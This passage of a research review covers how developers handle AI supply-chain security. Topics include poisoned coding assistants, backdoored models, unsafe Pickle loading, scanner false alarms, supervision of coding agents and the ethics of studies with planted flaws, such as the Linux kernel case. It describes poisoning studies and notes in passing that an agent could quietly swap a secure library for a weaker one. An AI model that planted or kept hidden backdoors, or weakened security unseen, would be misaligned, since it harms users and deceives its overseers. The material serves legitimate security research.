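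The experiment closest to the poisoning study tested whether warnings help. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelancers a password task under four conditions. In three, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated method that protects passwords poorly. Warnings, security prompts and official guidelines all raised awareness, but 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one, often confident that it was secure.

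A warning is therefore useful but unreliable, even when it concerns a well-known weakness. It would probably help less if the flaw in a poisoned suggestion were harder to recognise. In a real attack, developers would also get no warning unless someone had already discovered the attack.

### Supervising coding agents

The tools in Oh and colleagues' experiment offered code that developers could read and paste in themselves. A coding agent, by contrast, can change many files, run the program and correct its own errors before the developer looks at anything. The developer increasingly specifies the task and reviews the result.

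Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then observed coding sessions with Google's Gemini CLI agent (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026). None of the developers they observed included a security requirement in their first request, even though the interviews should have primed them and some had just described the relevant dangers. The researchers conclude that developers now think about security mainly when reviewing code, while also under time pressure.

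Some of the 15 had developed their own precautions. They limited what an agent was allowed to do, kept templates for security-related requests or asked the agent at the end whether any security problems remained. According to Bappy and colleagues, these precautions worked when people used them, but no employer or tool required them. Asking a poisoned agent to check its own work may be of little use. A separate reviewer, human or automated, would be safer.

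Experienced users know that review can fail. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of their own code, and ten about security vulnerabilities. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in with them only at important stages. Constant interruptions would remove much of the benefit of an agent, but less frequent check-ins leave more code to review at once.

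Other research looks at supervision as a whole. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026) found that developers start supervising an agent while configuring it and planning the work, and continue with repeated checks, using improvised methods that are still changing. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), experienced developers brought their own tasks to 40-minute sessions with agents. This avoids one weakness of the poisoning experiment, which paid participants only $12 for tasks unrelated to their jobs.

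*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a more direct test of attention. The researchers recruited 44 people with basic Python skills to work with a coding agent on several tasks in a row while smart glasses recorded where they looked. The experiment was designed to show how supervision changes over repeated tasks and whether a visible failure makes people check more closely. It includes a condition in which the agent's code is correct, a kind of comparison the poisoning experiment lacked. But an attacker would try to keep a poisoned agent from failing visibly, so a developer who checks carefully only after seeing a failure would remain exposed.

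The percentages from 2023 are weak evidence about present tools. CodeGen was a small model even then, and current agents write far better code and can test it. The researchers also made sure that ordinary requests would trigger insecure suggestions, while a real attacker would have to guess what people will ask and poison a model they actually use. For developers who use a large company's agent, the risk depends on that company's training data and controls, not on a model that a stranger has uploaded to a hub.

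The developers' behavior in 2023 is more relevant. The later studies also found people who left security out of their requests, used code without checking it and gave up a secure method when it caused trouble. With agents, developers may no longer make some of these decisions themselves. An agent that runs into an error with a secure library could replace the library with something weaker, and the developer would see only a working program.

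A new experiment would need different comparison groups, because developers working without an assistant are becoming a less useful baseline and harder to recruit. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people for using AI when they were supposed to work without it, and one freelancer withdrew from their pilot study after learning that AI was not allowed. Giving one group an ordinary agent and another a poisoned version of the same agent would match how people now work, and would finally separate the effect of poisoning from the agent's ordinary mistakes.

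## What public repositories show developers doing

People in experiments and surveys know they are being studied, but developers who publish code are rarely thinking about researchers. Their repositories therefore offer a check on what people say and on what they do in a laboratory. A repository holds a project's files and its full history of changes, each recorded as a commit. Other people can propose a change by opening a pull request, which the owner may merge, reject or ignore.

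### The move to a safer file format

Safetensors, the format without executable code, came out in September 2022. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly publishers adopted it. The researchers started with all 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2024 and kept those that were older than the format, had changed in 2024 and contained a saved model. This left 1,032 repositories, with 4,889 commits that added or changed model files.

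Only 418 of these commits (9%) added safetensors files. The earliest three came six days after the format's release, all from one person who had helped develop it. Adoption picked up in 2023, but PyTorch's format, which relies on Pickle, was still the most common in 2024.

Few publishers switched to safetensors on their own. Of the 418 commits, 95.7% merged a pull request from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which makes a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and offers it to the owner. The tool made 131 of the conversions on one day in March 2024, which looks more like a bulk update than separate decisions by publishers. Casey and colleagues could not explain the peak but suspect that it followed a new version of the tool.

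Accepting the new file does not remove the old one. The PyTorch files remained in 394 repositories, or 98.7% of those that had used the tool. People who download such a model may open the unsafe version, depending on which file their software selects. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers often keep these files for older software, and monthly downloads of Pickle models on Hugging Face were still rising.

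The 1,032 repositories all predate the format, so their owners could not have used it from the start. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 newer model repositories, created between July 2025 and June 2026 and each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Pickle therefore seems to be fairly uncommon among popular new models, but the publishers still using it included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one of the models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

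### Conversion requests that nobody merged

Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the conversion tool's pull requests. Owners had merged 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. The researchers suggest that developers either distrust the tool or do not want to use it.

A simpler explanation is that many owners never asked for a conversion. Anyone can run the tool on any public model, so the request may come from a stranger, and the owner may have stopped maintaining the model long ago. Requests from Hugging Face staff had a merge rate of 93%, perhaps because staff were often converting models that they or their colleagues maintained. Ignoring a request can also be prudent, because accepting new weights from a stranger is risky. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that attackers could hijack the tool.

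Only 27 of the requests had at least two comments from people, and these give some idea of the owners' reasons. The owners were mainly concerned with whether the new file worked. Some reported that the converted model crashed, would not load or performed worse. One developer questioned the point of the format. In a similar exchange, another developer answered that the format was less about "precaution" than about faster loading.

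For a wider range of opinions, the researchers read 418 discussions (coincidentally, also the number of commits) from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face. In favour of safetensors, developers mentioned the dangers of Pickle, faster loading and that they expected the industry to switch. Against it, they mentioned models that the format could not store, errors in loading and saving, and models that behaved differently after conversion. The discussions can't be used to estimate how common each reason is, because the researchers calculated the sample size for a random sample but chose the Stack Overflow and GitHub posts whose wording best matched their search phrase.

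Commits alone would not have revealed these reasons. A publisher who switches for speed leaves the same record as one who switches for safety.

### How flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues studied the users, rather than the publishers, of 16,977 flagged models. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one repository. The rest may have no users, or their users may keep their code private. The search would also miss a program that assembles the model's name while it runs.

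| Route | Flagged models involved | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning | 136 | 419 new models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

These figures measure possible exposure, not harm. A package counts if its repository mentions a flagged model, even if the package never loads it. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Fine-tuned models do not necessarily inherit the weakness, and scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419, though many of the others may never have been scanned. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment-analysis model, only four had moved to safetensors, and most had no scan result.

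Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, to see how developers load flagged models. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker and turned the code into a graph of how data moves through the program. An algorithm then searched for structures that recurred around the marker across projects.

Most often, the code passed the model's name straight to a loading or downloading function, or stored it in a variable first. Some programs loaded the model only if a condition held, but in every recurring pattern the condition was practical, such as whether the model was already on the computer, rather than a safety check. The algorithm looks for common patterns, so it would probably miss the occasional developer who checked for safety.

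The researchers then looked more closely at 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the weakness, and judged 553 of them unprotected. In 533 cases, the danger was a file that could run code when loaded. Developers had used a function with no safeguard in 272 of these cases, and had left out or turned off an available safeguard in the other 261. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run through the "trust remote code" setting.

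Leaving out a setting is weak evidence of carelessness, because the developer may not know it exists and the default may be safe. The 553 unprotected places include 16 that load Keras models without mentioning safe_mode, which is normally on. Explicitly allowing a model's custom code to run is better evidence of a decision, but some models do not work without that permission, so the developer's choice is often whether to use the model at all. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%).

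Scanners had not flagged any of the models in this closer analysis for a backdoor, so the results don't show how developers treat the risk of backdoors.

### What a scanner's warning is worth

Developers may have good reason to ignore scanner warnings, which are often false. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the Pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, and labelled 21 of them unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Fickling, another scanner, wrongly flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could scan.

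These scanners judge a file mainly by the names of the Python functions it uses. Many harmless object-detection models in the YOLO family rely on a common function that is also useful to attackers. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces what the file would do with each function and asks a language model whether this looks like an attack. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The comparison with other scanners somewhat favours the new one, because the test set includes the 21 harmless files that all the others had wrongly flagged.

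The 16,977 flags come from a different database, so the 25.1% figure does not apply to them. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the flags by hand and acknowledge that some may be unreliable. In addition, all 21 false alarms came from popular repositories, and malicious files may be more common among models that few people use.

Counts of flawed code depend just as much on the tool. Siddiq and colleagues ran two code checkers, Bandit and Semgrep, on repositories with custom code from several hubs. Bandit found problems in a larger share of these repositories on OpenCSG (31.92%) than on ModelScope (6.73%), but the reverse was true for Semgrep (4.54% on OpenCSG and 15.94% on ModelScope). On both hubs, about three quarters or more of Bandit's findings concerned a single low-risk coding habit.

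### What developers report in public

Developers also report problems in public discussions. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models. A search for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of them. The researchers labelled some posts by hand and trained a small language model to find similar ones, which raised the total to 312,868 security posts, or 14% of the collection.

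When the researchers read a sample of the posts, 13.3% were not about security. If that share holds for the full set, about 270,000 posts are about security, plus any that the model missed. Reports rose steeply up to 2024, but so did use of these sites, so the rise does not show that the average developer had become more aware of security.

The researchers then read 753 of the posts closely and labelled every problem and every solution they contained.

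| Subject | Problem labels | Solution labels |
|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The study does not count unsolved problems, and the gaps between the columns do not provide that count, because one post can have several labels and the solution to a problem with a model may be labelled as software. In one discussion of images altered to deceive a model, developers proposed stricter checks on the program's input, which the researchers labelled as secure coding. Some solutions were only suggestions that nobody may have carried out. Even so, only about five of the 753 posts offered a solution specific to data, such as removing names from medical texts.

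The researchers define security broadly enough to include accidents. Their largest group of problems, with 325 labels, is incompatible software, such as a program that crashes on a file type it does not recognise. By this definition, the independent agent developers who called false answers a security problem were right. Unsafe loading came up 85 times, so at least some developers know about it and warn others.

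Data-integrity problems, including poisoning, received only 29 labels, possibly because developers can report only what they notice. A backdoored model would not give its users the kind of signs that exposed a cryptocurrency miner that attackers put into a package from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO. Developers noticed that the package did not match its source code, and developers on other projects found the miner running in their own applications. The main discussion drew more than 150 interactions.

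Siddiq and colleagues studied a single danger, reading 612 discussions about settings that let a model's own code run. They report persistent confusion about what these settings imply. Because they found the discussions by searching for the settings' names, they missed developers who had never heard of the settings. Awareness may therefore be lower than the discussions suggest.

### What a trace says about awareness

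A developer who loads a flagged model may not know about the flag, may not care, may have decided it was a false alarm, or may run the model on an isolated machine. The code can look the same in each case, because isolation is usually set up outside the program. Some of the code may also be older than the flag.

Other traces are better evidence of what developers knew. A developer who removes a model the day after a warning appears has probably read the warning. Code comments and forum questions can also be evidence. But most developers leave no such evidence, and its absence does not show that they were unaware.

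Nguyen and colleagues suggest surveying developers about why they choose these models. A stronger test would be to tell a random half of the developers about the flag and see how many in each half change their code. This would raise ethical questions because it would be an experiment on people, not just a study of their code.

None of these studies include private company code. It may be safer, since some companies approve models and packages centrally, or less safe, since no outsider can point out a mistake. Even code that a company publishes may not show checks that another team made before the developer received the model. Public repositories also include coursework and abandoned experiments. One of the unsafe examples that Nguyen and colleagues quote comes from a repository with "AI-Experiment" in its name.

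### Stated caution and recorded behaviour

Developers' statements about checking models largely match their practice. Few of the model users in Ajibode and colleagues' survey said they inspected a base model, which is consistent with the lack of checks in public code. Much of the code also relies on the framework's defaults for security, which is consistent with the trust in frameworks that developers expressed in interviews.

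Software and outside tools account for most of the problems that developers report in public. When Grosse and colleagues' participants named their own concerns, they likewise brought up ordinary security more often than attacks on models.

Practitioners put poisoning first when researchers gave them a list of attacks, but developers rarely mention it unprompted. A list may make people worry about attacks they would not have thought of themselves. They may also worry about poisoning but have no incident to report.

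Developers' stated caution and their behaviour differ most when they load models. More than half of the participants in Digregorio and colleagues' survey worried about malicious code when they saw a script with PyTorch's safeguard turned off, yet unprotected loading is common in public code. The survey participants and the developers who wrote that code are different groups, so the comparison does not show that anyone ignored their own worries. The survey also drew participants' attention to the setting, whereas in everyday work a developer can load a model with one short line of code that does not include it.

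## Ethics approval and the protection of participants

Unlike analyses of published code, user studies take up people's time, and some also mislead participants or watch them fail at tasks they do for a living. An ethics board therefore usually reviews the plan before the study starts. American universities call this board an institutional review board (IRB).

### When a study counts as research on people

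In the United States, federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual* lists surveys, interviews and cognitive experiments as examples, and counts any study as research if the researchers intend to publish or present the results. If a company planted a backdoor only to find out whether its own engineers need training, the exercise would probably fall outside the definition, even though it could embarrass the engineers as much as a research study could.

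The rules also define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. *Definition of Human Subjects Research*, from the National Institutes of Health, reproduces the rules' wording. An interview is an interaction, and giving someone a secretly poisoned coding assistant is an intervention, so most interviews, surveys and experiments with developers involve human subjects.

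The words "about whom" are open to interpretation. A survey that asks an engineer only which file formats the company uses collects information about the company, so a board may decide that it has no human subjects. If the survey also asks whether the engineer worries about malicious files, the engineer is clearly a human subject.

Many interviews and surveys then qualify for an exemption under section 46.104 of the federal regulation, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). For adults, at least one of these conditions must hold:

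- The researchers record the answers in a way that does not let anyone readily identify the participants.
- Disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The board carries out a limited review of how the researchers will protect privacy and confidentiality.

Interviews about model security can easily fail the second condition. An engineer who says in a recorded interview that nobody checks the company's models could lose their job over it, so the researchers would need to meet one of the other two conditions.

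A separate exemption covers brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to in advance. It applies only if the researchers have no reason to expect participants to find the task offensive or embarrassing. It is debatable whether a code review that most people fail meets that condition. The exemption also excludes deception, unless participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them or not tell them the study's purpose. An experiment with a hidden backdoor would need that agreement or a fuller review.

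Fresno State, a university in California, requires researchers to register even exempt studies, and the head of a department's review committee may still ask for a full review.

### Review and data protection in Britain

Britain has no general law requiring ethics review for research outside medicine. Universities require it under their own policies, partly because funders expect them to, and often let departments review low-risk studies. Langford and colleagues, most of whom worked at British universities, obtained approval from a departmental board.

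Ethics approval does not replace the legal duty to protect participants' data. The UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person. This includes a recorded voice, a username visible in a screen recording, and a transcript labelled "P7" if the researchers still have a list showing who P7 is. The European Union's version imposes very similar duties.

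Researchers need a legal basis for using such data. Public universities usually rely on their task of doing research in the public interest, so a signed consent form serves an ethical purpose but is often not the legal basis for keeping the recording. Researchers must also tell participants who holds the data, why, for how long and who else will receive it. They must collect only the data they need and keep it secure. If the study is likely to pose a high risk to participants, they must formally assess that risk before starting.

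Data-protection law does not cover anonymous data, but removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. In a study of 15 people at small companies, a job title and a description of the product may be enough for a colleague to recognise a participant.

### The Menlo Report

Legal definitions leave out many of the people whom security research can affect. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, trace security research's own ethical principles to a 2009 dispute among network researchers over whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The dispute led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which sets out four principles for research on information technology. Three of them come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on medical and behavioural research.

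- **Respect for persons.** People should decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who cannot decide freely need extra protection. A student may find it hard to refuse a lecturer, as may an employee whose manager has volunteered the team.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should avoid harm where they can and weigh what remains against the likely benefits.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly. It would be hard to justify always testing risky designs on poorly paid freelancers if large companies gain most from the results.
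- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for the consequences. This is the principle that Menlo added.

The principles can conflict. A concealed experiment might teach researchers a great deal and harm nobody, yet still deny participants an informed choice. In the guidelines for its 2026 security conference, the computing association USENIX asks authors who face such a conflict to explain which principle they followed and why. It adds that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

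### What the conferences require

Much of the research on developers and model security appears at a few conferences, which have become a second check on ethics. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the requirement surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the section.

For 2026, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page that considers everyone the research might affect, including the research team and society at large. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that the scope is this broad because security research can disrupt services, expose sensitive information or give attackers new methods, and so harm people who never took part.

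For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. It expects studies that use established methods to need only a limited analysis. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject one on ethical grounds.

USENIX does not accept a board's approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis, because it does not expect boards to understand security research well. Authors who have no board, but whose study would need approval elsewhere, should say so clearly. The 2025 guidelines were more specific and encouraged these authors to describe how they had dealt with ethical questions without a board. For example, a team might describe advice from an outside specialist or changes it made after a pilot study.

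The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires a completed ethics field with every 2027 submission and an ethics section in every accepted paper. If reviewers flag a paper, a research ethics committee examines it and may recommend rejection. The previous year's call, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, required authors whose studies involved people to disclose, "if applicable", whether each author's ethics board had approved the study or waived review. Authors without a board could therefore submit, but they still had to explain how they had treated participants ethically and with respect. The call did not suggest an alternative to board review.

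Stricter rules may not lead to better decisions. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security and privacy researchers and concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of training in ethics. Several interviewees warned that too much regulation would encourage box-ticking, such as having a language model write the ethics section. A compulsory ethics section also comes too late to protect anyone if researchers first think about ethics when they write the paper.

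### Risks particular to this field

Interviews about security can reveal facts that an employer wants to keep secret. One IBM developer described a known vulnerability in another team's tool, and a quotation like that could identify both the tool and the speaker. Researchers can remove company names, describe jobs in broad terms and let participants check their quotations. Survey links can also identify participants. Kakkad and colleagues sent each participant a unique link, which helps prevent duplicate answers but can also connect the answers to an email address if the researchers record who received which link.

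A participant might also reveal a flaw that endangers the public. The researchers have promised confidentiality, but USENIX expects them to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them. They can resolve this conflict much more easily in advance, by telling participants in the consent form what they will do with such information.

Failing a security task can hurt a professional's reputation. Oh and colleagues recruited developers from companies they had worked with or where they had personal connections. Their paper replaces names with codes but reports some participants' results alongside their years of experience. A manager who knew who had taken part might be able to work out who had written insecure code. Reporting experience in broad ranges would make this harder with little loss to the analysis.

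An experiment on unsafe loading could put the participant's computer at risk. Researchers can replace the malicious part with something harmless, such as an instruction that only records that someone opened the file, and provide an isolated machine for the task. They should not run even the harmless version on a participant's work laptop, because the employer owns the laptop and has not agreed to the experiment, and running hidden code on it may be illegal. Digregorio and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey by showing people scripts to read.

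Planted code can also reach people outside the study. To make their poisoned assistant realistic, Oh and colleagues published it as a working extension on Microsoft's official marketplace, where anyone could have installed it. They added a warning to its description and ran the server that produced its suggestions only during the laboratory study. Limiting the server was the stronger protection, because people often install software without reading the description, and the extension could not suggest anything when the server was off.

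The same risk arises when researchers share their materials so that others can repeat the study. USENIX wants authors to publish such materials but lets them hold some back, for example when attackers could use a method before defences are in place. A clear label may be enough for a backdoored model file within a research archive, but it will not help much if someone copies the file to a model hub without the label.

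### Consent, concealment and debriefing

A consent form should explain what participants will do, what the researchers will record, what the risks are and whom to contact. It should also say that taking part is voluntary and that people can stop at any time without penalty. This means that the researchers should not tell managers which employees refused to take part or left early.

Participants can easily leave a session, but it is harder to withdraw their data afterwards. Once researchers have separated the answers from the names, they may be unable to find one person's contribution. The GDPR also lets them refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. A consent form can avoid a dispute by giving a deadline for participants to have their data removed.

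Full disclosure conflicts with the purpose of many security studies, since developers write noticeably safer code when they know that security matters. Researchers therefore often conceal a study's purpose, or a danger in its materials, until the task is over. Langford and colleagues did this mildly by asking people which model they preferred before mentioning backdoors. The Bonn researchers went further by inventing a company and hiring freelancers who did not know they were in a study and so could not consent to it.

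USENIX asks authors who deceive participants to consider carefully whether the deception is necessary. The Bonn group later concluded that studies like its own need not deceive freelancers. Researchers can often get most of the benefit of deception, without mentioning security, by telling participants that they will learn the full purpose only at the end. Anyone bothered by this can then decline.

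After a study that involves deception, researchers should debrief participants by explaining what they hid and why. USENIX generally expects this even when the deception was mild. In a study of planted flaws, a good debriefing would show participants the flaw, tell them how many others missed it and let them withdraw their data once they know the study's purpose. Debriefing also has a practical use, because a developer who accepted a fixed encryption key from a poisoned assistant may otherwise use the same code at work.

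Deciding when to debrief participants can be hard when they know each other. All 11 participants in Langford and colleagues' study came from one department, so anyone who heard the answers early could have passed them on. Researchers can ask participants not to share the answers, or send everyone the full explanation after the last session.

Pay also affects how freely people choose to take part. A very large sum may persuade someone to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, while a very small one undervalues their time and may attract only people with little else to do. Kakkad and colleagues paid $5 for a ten-minute survey ($30 an hour) and $50 for an hour of exercises. Mink and colleagues paid their interviewees about $59 an hour. Oh and colleagues gave experienced developers $12 for three programming tasks and an interview, which was closer to a token of thanks. Participants who leave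 early should receive a fair share of the payment so that they don't lose money by withdrawing.

### What the main studies report

| Study | Ethics board | Consent and withdrawal | Withheld at first | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and colleagues | Approved by a departmental board | Signed forms; free to quit at any time | That models might contain backdoors | Not stated |
| Briglia and colleagues | Not stated | Signed consent forms; right to withdraw not stated | That models might contain backdoors | Not stated |
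| Oh and colleagues (laboratory) | Approved by the university's IRB | Consent form; free to withdraw at any time | The focus on security and the poisoning of the tools | $12 |
| Kakkad and colleagues (survey) | Approved by the institution's IRB | Not stated | Not stated | $5 for ten minutes |
| Kakkad and colleagues (exercises) | Approved by Carnegie Mellon's IRB | Not stated | Not stated | $50 for one hour |

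Researchers may still have taken a step marked "not stated." For example, the ethics board that approved Kakkad and colleagues' study documents would normally have expected a consent procedure, although the paper does not describe one. The researchers also report that they collected no identifying information or recordings during the exercises, which protects participants better than promising to store recordings safely.

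Briglia and colleagues refer to "ethics consent forms" but do not name an ethics board. They repeated Langford and colleagues' procedure, but this would not be a sufficient justification under the USENIX guidelines, because authors should not assume that the ethical analysis of an earlier study applies to their own. The risks in the two studies were similar and low, but the later study included people from industry, who may have had more to lose than students if their employers learned how they had done.

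Both studies warned participants halfway through, which removed most of the concealment, but neither paper reports whether the researchers showed participants the backdoors afterwards. Oh and colleagues interviewed their participants at the end of each session, but their ethics statement does not mention telling them that the assistant had been poisoned. A sentence on debriefing in each of these papers would help anyone planning a similar study.

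### The Linux kernel patches

A University of Minnesota study became the best-known case in which an ethics board's decision did not settle the ethical question. In 2020, researchers there tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by disguising them as small improvements. Using invented names, they emailed a few such patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. They planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before it could enter the kernel. They did not ask the maintainers for consent beforehand, as Hantke and colleagues note.

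The researchers had not thought of the experiment as research on people, so they did not consult their university's board beforehand. When they later did, the board decided that the study was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption. The researchers argued that they were examining the patch-review process and collected no personal information about the reviewers.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting. In April 2021, maintainers received more faulty patches from the same university and suspected that the experiment was still going on. The researchers said the new patches came from a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, announced that the kernel project would stop accepting contributions from the university and began to remove earlier ones. The university suspended the research, and the researchers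 apologised and withdrew the paper.

Volunteers and company engineers then had to check the university's past work. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that they had re-examined 435 contributions and that most were sound, but 39 needed fixing. It also found that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches from the experiment. Without the review, some of the 39 might have gone unnoticed, but the maintainers had not chosen to spend their time this way.

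The board's decision is hard to defend even under the federal definition. The researchers emailed maintainers and used their responses as data, and the "process" being studied consisted of people making decisions. But the opposite decision might not have prevented the harm, because a board that thought mainly about personal data could have approved the experiment after asking the researchers to leave out the maintainers' names.

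That would still have ignored the wasted time, the damage to trust between contributors and maintainers, and the risk to every Linux user if a patch had slipped through. Boards may also lack the technical knowledge to recognise such risks. Because this board gave its opinion after the experiment, it could not have improved the design.

The question was worth studying. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, planted by someone who had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Researchers could have studied this danger with the agreement of the project's leaders, or asked maintainers to volunteer for a test at some unannounced time in the following year. The volunteers would be a little more alert than usual, but this would probably fade over the year. Companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in much the same way.

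Conference rules now address several of these problems. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells authors who experiment on other people's live systems to explain how they limited the harm, and it counts wasting staff time and upsetting or confusing operators as harm. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then describe how others might avoid it. Both sets of rules apply mainly when researchers submit a paper, after any harm has happened. Hantke and colleagues discuss earlier proposals to register studies in advance and to share review boards between institutions, which could involve specialists before an experiment begins.

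### Whether public posts need review

Studies of public repositories and forums rarely involve contact with people. They usually have no human subjects under the American definition, because a post that anyone can read is not private information. An ethics board may still want to confirm this, especially if a forum requires membership or its users discuss sensitive matters.

The GDPR applies to public data about identifiable people, including their usernames. Researchers who collect such data from a website must normally inform the people concerned, unless this would take disproportionate effort. That exception would probably apply to one of Nguyen and colleagues' studies, because it involved 2.2 million discussions. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an account of ethics for studies that analyse data derived from people, even if the data are anonymised.

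The main risk comes when researchers publish examples. Anyone can paste a quoted forum post into a search engine and find its author, so paraphrasing protects people better than removing the username. Naming a repository that contains unsafe code also shows attackers where to look. Before publishing, researchers should warn the owner and give them time to fix the code, or change the example enough that nobody can trace it.

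Full board review seems unnecessary for a study that only counts file formats or settings across thousands of repositories. It makes more sense when researchers link accounts across sites, quote individuals or judge a named person's competence. An experiment that warns a random half of developers about a flagged model clearly involves human subjects, and the researchers would need to decide how long they can fairly leave the other half without a warning.
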